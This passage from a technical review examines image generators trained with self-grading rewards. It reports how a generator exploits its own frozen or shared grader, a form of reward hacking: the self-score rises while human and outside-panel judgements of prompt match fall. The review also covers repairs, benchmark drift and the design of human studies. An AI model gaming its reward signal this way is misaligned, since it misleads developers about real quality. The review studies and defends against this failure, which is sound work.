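| Denoising confidence | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

With both semantic graders, the self-score rose while the panel's score fell. Chen and Pan call this self-verifier capture. The frozen grader never changed, so its result is ordinary exploitation of a fixed grader. DPG-Bench scores also fell, by 3.0 points with the frozen grader and 3.9 with the shared one.

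Denoising confidence failed in a different way. GenEval scores hardly changed, but the samples for each prompt became much more alike, as one would expect from a measure that favours typical images. Denoising confidence did bring improvement in Kim and Cho's experiments, which used a stronger generator, longer prompts and a KL penalty.

People could see the damage from semantic self-grading. Three raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. When they had a preference, they judged the original generator's images a better match to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-grader version and 74% with the shared-grader version. They found no clear difference in visual quality. The most common faults were in actions or poses, spatial relations and setting, while wrong objects were less common. A developer who checks only for distorted bodies or garish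 colours would probably miss these faults.

### How training changed the shared grader

The GenEval gap between the frozen and shared graders is only 1.8 points. Other trained versions in the study have standard errors of about 0.6 to 1.6 points, so this gap alone is weak evidence that sharing weights does extra harm.

A fixed test gives better evidence. Before training, Chen and Pan collected 300 prompts, each with one latent that satisfied it and one that didn't, and had the grader score the same pairs at every checkpoint. They report AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the grader scores a good latent above a bad one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect grading gives 1.

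The shared grader's AUC fell in all five runs, from 0.812 to a median of 0.630. The grader got worse even at telling good latents from noise, though its largest loss was on near misses. The frozen grader's AUC stayed at 0.812 because neither its weights nor the test changed. This confirms that the experiment isolated the grader properly, but it doesn't show that the frozen grader remained accurate on new images.

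The gap between the rise in self-score and the fall in panel score was also larger in every shared run than in any frozen run. If sharing made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. In a separate set of runs, the panel's score fell by 1.19 with a shared grader and 0.58 with a frozen one. So freezing the grader prevented about half the loss on the panel, but only about a fifth of the loss on GenEval.

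### Staleness and refreshes without new information

The frozen grader also became stale. Its rank correlation with the panel had fallen from 0.76 to 0.18 by the time the KL divergence from the original generator was about 12.

Some of this drop may come from selection. Training removes samples with low self-scores, and correlations tend to weaken when the remaining samples span a narrower range. The panel's graders could also become less accurate on unfamiliar images. But the drop is large, and the human ratings confirm that the generator got worse at following prompts while the self-score rose.

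Chen and Pan also tried refreshing the grader over five rounds of 2,000 steps each. Between rounds, the grader labelled samples from the current generator, trained on its own labels, and was frozen again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh and then declined. Peak agreement fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth, based on three seeds.

The labels probably repeated the grader's own mistakes. Dual-IPO's more favourable result with self-made labels also relied on human ones.

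### Locking the grader and checking a few samples outside

Chen and Pan's repair has three parts. The first lets the grader share the generator's weights for 250 steps, then freezes a copy of the grader for the rest of training. The shared steps are meant to let the grader follow the generator's early changes.

Locking the grader after the warm-up removed 89% of the extra gap between self-score and panel score that sharing had caused. But the warm-up seems to have helped little. The panel's score fell by 0.54 with the locked grader and by 0.58 with one frozen from the start, and individual runs overlapped. The locked grader's AUC had also already fallen by 0.056 by the time it was locked. A developer could reasonably freeze the grader at the start, which is simpler.

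The second part is to score each finished latent $z_0$ at several noise levels and add the results:

$$s = \sum_{t} R\big((1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon\big), \qquad t \in \{0,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75\}$$

A latent now has to score well with the grader even after added noise has hidden some of its detail, which makes narrow exploits harder. Computing the extra scores takes little time because the latents don't have to be decoded.

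The third part is to send a few samples to the outside panel. To choose them, the system keeps the current, still-changing version of the grader as a warning device. For each sample it computes

$$h = R_{\text{current}}(z_0) - R_{\text{locked}}(z_0)$$

A large positive $h$ means that training has inflated the sample's score. The system squares the gaps, averages them over the group and smooths the result over time. When this drift measure is in the top quarter of its recent values, the system decodes the three samples with the largest $h$ in the group of 12 and sends them to the panel. The panel therefore receives one sample in sixteen, since it gets a quarter of the samples from a quarter of the steps.

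The panel's score replaces the self-score for those three samples. To put the two on the same scale, the system finds where the panel score falls among scores for the original generator's images. A score at the 84th percentile, for example, becomes +1. The system also uses these checks to estimate how far off the self-score tends to be at each value of $h$, and corrects the self-scores of the other nine samples in the group accordingly.

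### Results on two models

Chen and Pan tested the repair on Scale-RAE and on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Show-o2. In *Show-o2*, Xie, Yang and Shou (2025) built that model to interpret and generate both images and videos. As a demanding comparison, Chen and Pan also had a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, grade how well each sample matched the prompt. The table gives GenEval scores out of 100 and the time per training step on Scale-RAE.

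| Training scores | Samples graded outside | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 49.5 | 73.0 | – |
| Locked self-grader | None | 44.9 | 69.4 | 2.51 |
| Outside panel | All | 51.5 | 74.3 | 7.43 |
| Qwen | All | 56.0 | 76.8 | 10.38 |
| Locked self-grader and panel | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 2.64 |
| The same, with several noise levels | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 2.88 |
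| Full repair, with samples chosen by drift | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 2.91 |
| Full repair | 1 in 32 | 57.5 | 77.4 | 2.72 |

The full repair beat grading every sample with Qwen on both models, and also on DPG-Bench. At one sample in 32 it still scored slightly higher, but the difference on GenEval was within the margin of error. When raters had a preference, they said the repaired generator matched the prompt better than the Qwen-trained one 61% of the time.

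On Scale-RAE, scoring at several noise levels added 4.1 points, and using drift to choose which samples got outside grades added another 1.7. That choice mattered more when outside grades were scarcer. When one sample in 64 got an outside grade, the full repair scored 53.5, compared with 50.1 when the system spread the same number of grades evenly. The score of 50.1 is barely above the original generator's, so scoring at several noise levels doesn't remove the need for outside grades.

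More grading by the outside panel did not always improve results. Without the extra noise levels, GenEval peaked when the panel graded one sample in sixteen and fell to 53.1 at one in four. When the panel graded every sample, its own score rose far more than in any other run, but GenEval reached only 51.5. The panel's graders measure general preference as well as how well an image matches the prompt, and a generator can exploit them too.

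The full repair makes a step 3.6 times faster than grading everything with Qwen, not 16 times, because generating and updating still take most of the time. A run of 2,000 steps takes about 97 minutes instead of almost six hours. The relative saving would probably be smaller with a larger generator, since each sample would take longer to make but the same time to grade.

Chen and Pan also tried a KL penalty instead of outside checks. Weak penalties let the panel's score fall, and strong ones kept the self-score from rising much. No setting met both of their targets. They tested the penalty only with the shared grader, and they measured learning by the rise in self-score, which is unreliable when the grader is changing. A penalty might still work well with a frozen grader, as it did with outside graders in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

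### How far these results apply

The panel consists of learned graders, which have faults too. HPS, for example, did little better than chance on Hong and colleagues' malformed images. In Chen and Pan's human study, the panel agreed with the majority of raters on 76% of the prompts where there was a majority. That level of agreement is high enough to detect a large decline but too low to settle small differences. The repair also uses the panel's scores for training, so they aren't an independent measure of the repaired generator.

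The training did not use GenEval or DPG-Bench, but both are also automatic measures, and GenEval is becoming outdated. The human study covered only 100 prompts, with one image from each generator. It also didn't compare the repaired generator with the original, so the claim that the repair improved the generator depends on the benchmarks.

Both models are small, and Scale-RAE was weak to begin with. Show-o2 is stronger, but self-grading with a frozen grader lowered its GenEval score too, by 3.6 points. Chen and Pan fully compared frozen and shared graders only on Scale-RAE. Nobody knows yet how much a shared grader would deteriorate in a much larger model.

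The amount of training can't fully explain the successes in *Read It Back* and the work of Pan and colleagues, because the BAGEL run used about 195,000 images, compared with 24,000 in each of Chen and Pan's main runs. The type of score is a more likely cause. Chen and Pan used a "yes" score, which also failed to improve GenEval in *Read It Back*, though it did much less damage there. Each update to BAGEL also averaged over 32 prompts instead of one, which makes the updates less erratic.

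How much training changes the grader may also depend on the architecture. *SRUM* describes BAGEL as having separate groups of weights for different tasks that exchange information through shared attention. If training mainly changes the group that generates images, the grader may stay almost the same. Pan and colleagues report that X-Omni's fine-grained understanding of images improved during training, so changes to shared weights don't always damage the grader.

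A developer can check for such damage with little effort by repeating Chen and Pan's fixed test. Before training, the developer collects a good and a bad image for each of a few hundred prompts, and the grader scores these same images at every checkpoint. If the AUC falls, training is damaging the grader. A steady AUC rules out this damage, but the generator may still be exploiting the grader, as it can with a frozen grader that passes the test at every checkpoint.

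## Checking progress with measures kept outside the loop

To find out whether a round of training helped, the developer needs measures whose results are never used to train the generator. The developer generates images from prompts the loop has not used, scores them with a grader from another model family, and measures how varied they are. People also compare these images with the previous version's in a blind test. The developer then uses a rule written before the run to decide whether to keep the new version, stop or roll back.

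### Held-out prompts and a second grader

Li and colleagues, who developed Hindsight Twins, split the 800 prompts of the GenEval 2 benchmark into 400 for training and 400 for testing, and generated four images per test prompt. Testing on separate prompts helps detect a generator that has merely learned the training prompts. But both halves come from the same templates, so the researchers also tested on the original GenEval, which has similar short prompts, and on OneIG-Bench, which describes richer scenes.

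One rival method learned from the contrast between the user's prompt and the same prompt with a description of the observed error added. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 67.3 to 72.1 but lowered its OneIG-Bench score from 73.1 to 72.6. Some held-out prompts should therefore differ in kind from the training prompts, and ideally be real user requests.

A benchmark stops being an outside measure once training imitates it. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026) trained on prompts from GenEval's scripts, with a score designed for GenEval. *TDM-R1* (2026) covers similar tasks but adds five image-quality measures that it did not use in training, including DeQA and ImageReward.

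The second grader should come from a different model family because related models may share errors. Li and colleagues used a Qwen model as the critic and a smaller Qwen model for their main measure, so they repeated the test with InternVL3.5. Hindsight Twins raised Qwen-Image's score by 11.4 points with the Qwen grader and 8.8 with InternVL, so most of the gain did not depend on the grader's family. The two graders gave the untrained generator quite different scores, 33.9 and 50.4, so only changes measured with the same grader are meaningful.

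Generators with similar scores may rank differently under another grader. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for images built from several reference pictures, replaced its Gemini grader with GPT-5.4. The same three generators stayed on top, but the next three changed order.

### How many votes a 55% win rate needs

In a blind comparison, people choose between the new and previous versions' images for the same prompt, in random order and without knowing which is which. Suppose the new version truly wins 55% of the votes that express a preference. If the versions were equally good, the win rate over $n$ such votes would vary around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The usual test requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. To have an 80% chance of passing it when the true win rate is $p$, the developer needs

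$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

For $p = 0.55$ this comes to 783 votes, and an observed win rate of 53.5% is then enough to rule out chance. With only 100 votes, the observed rate must be about 60%, and a version that truly wins 55% of the time would reach that about one time in six.

Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) leaves ties out of its calculations and calls this a best case, because counting them can't make a difference easier to detect. In a human study in *ODC* (2026), 58% of visual fidelity judgements were ties. At that rate, getting 783 votes that aren't ties takes about 1,860 comparisons.

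Many published studies are too small to detect a 55% win rate. *SceneSmith* (2026), which tests a generator of indoor scenes, states this limitation more clearly than most. Its study collected 3,051 responses across 14 comparisons, enough to detect win rates of 63% or more. Detecting win rates of 53% to 55% would have taken 6 to 18 times as many responses.

The formula also assumes independent votes, but votes on the same pair of images are not independent. *EPIC* is a system that checks an image against each requirement in the prompt and then edits or redraws it. In its human study, three people judged each of 200 pairs for every rival method, giving 600 votes per method. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, those 600 votes provide about as much information as 375 independent ones. Extra votes are therefore more useful on new prompts than on the same pairs.

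A developer can save votes by running human studies less often. Suppose each of five rounds produces a version that beats the one before it 52% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fifth version then beats the original about 60% of the time. Detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 votes, but detecting 60% takes fewer than 200. So it makes sense to rely on automatic measures after each round and have people compare the current version with the last accepted one every few rounds.

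### Variety and a rule fixed in advance

Variety needs its own measure. The developer can generate $n$ images per prompt, turn each into a list of numbers $e_i$ with an image encoder that the loop doesn't use, and compute

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

$D$ is zero when all the images have the same encoding. The developer should average $D$ over prompts and compare the average with the original generator's. Images that ignore the prompt also differ more from one another, so a higher value isn't always better.

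Counting specific features complements this average. Li and colleagues used a vision-language model to count occurrences of sunset light, and a second model's results correlated with the first's at 0.98.

The exact thresholds in a stopping rule depend on the project. One possible version is:

1. Keep training while the second grader's score on held-out prompts stays at or above that of the last accepted version and variety stays above 90% of the original's.
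2. Every five rounds, collect 783 votes that express a preference. Accept the new version if it wins at least 53.5%.
3. Roll back to the last accepted version if either automatic measure fails twice in a row, or if the new version wins less than half the votes.
4. Stop after two human studies in a row without an accepted version.

Without a fixed rule, a developer can keep testing until something looks good. If ten rounds make no real difference and each is tested in a separate study, there is a 22% chance that at least one new version appears significantly better. Choosing the best of several checkpoints also inflates its score, so the developer should test the final version once, on prompts that weren't used in earlier decisions.

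A run by Li and colleagues shows why the checks have to continue. They trained FLUX.2-klein with the cross-author pair, the method that also picked up the critic's sunsets. After six rounds, the model's GenEval score was 79.6, compared with 77.5 for Hindsight Twins. By round twelve it had fallen to 72.6, below the original generator's 76.4, while Hindsight Twins had reached 78.8. The cross-author version's GenEval 2 score was still above the original's then, so a developer who tracked only GenEval 2 would have missed the decline.

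### How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

Outside measures also become outdated. An automatic benchmark needs prompts that are hard for generators but easy for its judge to assess, and a fixed judge can go out of date just as a fixed grader can.

GenEval has 553 prompts in six categories: single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts, positions, and colours assigned to two objects. A detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, finds the objects and draws boxes around them. CLIP identifies the objects' colours after the background is masked out, and a short program compares the positions of the boxes. When GenEval came out in 2023, its judgments matched people's on 83% of images.

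Some of its errors come from these rules. An image that correctly shows a suitcase under a table may fail because the two bounding boxes overlap too much. Other errors come from changes in the generators. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognised a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) but labelled one generated by BAGEL (2025) as a bench.

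To measure the drift, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators in *GenEval 2*. Three people judged each image, and the majority answer counted. Annotators answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that poor drawing would not affect the first answer. The last column of the table shows results for prompts that a language model had first expanded.

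| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score | Human score, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

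GenEval's error was within about three points for the two oldest generators but reached 17.7 points for Gemini, which it ranked below BAGEL and Qwen-Image even though people ranked it first. Papers often report improvements of two or three points on GenEval, so an error of that size can easily hide or reverse a real difference. With expanded prompts, people scored the four newest generators at about 95% or higher, which leaves almost no room to measure progress.

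Drift also affects how to interpret the GenEval results of trained generators. Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT reached 0.95 and 0.98 by training on GenEval's own pipeline, far above Gemini's 0.754 on the same pipeline. Such training probably works partly by teaching generators to draw objects in forms the detector recognises. In *EvoGen-Harness* (2026), Flow-GRPO scored 0.22 on GenEval 2, compared with 0.35 for Qwen-Image. If this was the version trained on GenEval, its lead over Qwen-Image on the old benchmark didn't carry over to the new one.

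The 2026 *EPIC* audit supports the same conclusion. GenEval marked 227 of the system's images as failures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) met the requirements, including 35 of the 41 failed counting images and all 16 of the failed two-object images. Accepting these judgments would raise the system's GenEval accuracy from 90% to about 98%.

However, GPT-5.5 is also a model, and it may be too lenient. The audit covered only failures, so it does not measure how many wrong images GenEval passed. The 84% is a share of those failures, not of all correct images, and GenEval had already passed about nine in ten images. The human annotations that Kamath and colleagues collected are stronger evidence of drift. A developer who repeats such an audit should have people check a sample of both failures and passes.

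### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts and relations). The prompts range from "two metal toys", which has three atoms, to a ten-atom prompt describing seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants.

Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per atom and records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the correct answer. For $N$ atoms, it combines them in two ways:

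$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many parts of the prompt are right, and the geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether all of them are right. Suppose a picture shows three brown monkeys instead of four, with probabilities of 0.98 for monkeys, 0.95 for brown and 0.10 for four. The AM is 0.68 and the GM is 0.45. The separate probabilities also show that the count is wrong.

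The geometric mean (GM) of the atom scores differs from the percentage of correct images because it gives partial credit to an image that people would score as zero. A single error also lowers the GM less when the prompt is longer. With nine atoms at 0.98 and one at 0.10, the GM is 0.78. This helps explain why Gemini's GM was 44.6 although people found that only 31.0% of its images met the whole prompt. For Qwen-Image, the figures were 33.8 and 26.8%. The method mostly preserved people's ranking of the generators.

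On individual images, the GM ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which used the same model but asked one question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues then repeated the test with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore was accurate for generators older than the grading model and became less accurate for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, possibly because a question about a single object is easier to answer when the picture looks unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues caution that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period, and they recommend open graders because a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

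Scores on GenEval 2 have already risen a great deal. *EvoGen-Harness* raised FLUX.1-dev's GM from 21 to 71 by improving the prompts, tools and checks around the model, without changing its weights. Newer benchmarks set harder tasks, which are also harder to grade. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes prompts for images such as 23 dice that add up to 131. When a vision-language model answered the hard questions directly, it agreed with people 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 91% when the system first drew boxes or lines on the image, checked them, and left the counting to a program.

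### When people's standards rise

Human ratings can also change while the product stays the same. The best evidence comes from language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. The study used only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024.

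For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose among voters who returned over at least a month, so a changing audience can't fully explain the increase. People's choices between the two answers were much more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

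Chen and colleagues also used the frozen pairs to correct each model's results. They estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

An image developer could do the same by mixing saved pairs of old images into every human study. Suppose people reject 15% of the saved pairs in the first study and 21% a year later, while rejections of the current generator's images stay at 15%. The generator has then improved about six points by the original standard, although its raw rejection rate hasn't changed. Saved images are a stricter control than frozen models, which still generate images from new prompts.

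This finding comes entirely from votes on text, so applying it to images is an inference. The votes ended in August 2024, and the data contain no prompts, so some of the rise could reflect harder questions. Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that people get used to better products, which could well apply to pictures too. But people may always object to a third arm, while their taste for glossy lighting could change in either direction. Researchers still need to measure how much image ratings drift, if at all. Until they do, side-by-side comparisons are safer than comparing this year's ratings with last year's. Rising standards can't explain GenEval's drift, because Kamath and colleagues had people judge old and new generators in the same study.

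### When the measures disagree

A human study should outweigh the grader score and the benchmark if it has enough votes and its questions cover the property at issue. The table lists the explanations to check first.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader's score rises, but outside measures stay flat or fall | Exploitation | Roll back, then replace or refresh the grader |
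| The grader and benchmark scores rise, but people see no difference | Shared errors, different prompts or too few votes | Have people judge the benchmark's own images |
| People prefer the new version, but the benchmark score is flat | The benchmark is saturated or its judge has drifted | Have people check a sample of passes and failures |
| People prefer the new version, but the grader score is flat | The grader is saturated | Test a new grader on current images |
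| Ratings fall, but the new version wins side by side | People's standards have risen | Correct the ratings with saved images |

*EPIC* illustrates the second row. The system raised its generator's GenEval 2 score from 34 to 71. On DrawBench, a separate set of 200 prompts, people found no significant difference between its images and those of four rival methods, including the unaided generator, in quality or match with the prompt. ImageReward fell from 1.21 to 1.04. These results are compatible, because GenEval 2 prompts contain many more countable requirements than DrawBench prompts. The human study was also too small to rule out a modest preference. A blind comparison on GenEval 2 images would show whether people can see the 37-point gain.

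Sometimes the measures disagree because they cover different qualities. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write code that draws each picture. This method met every requirement in 40.5% of the graded tasks, compared with 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator in the test, but its pictures scored lower on aesthetics. A developer of a diagram tool could reasonably accept that trade, while a developer of a poster tool probably would not, so the rule written before training should also state the priority of each quality.
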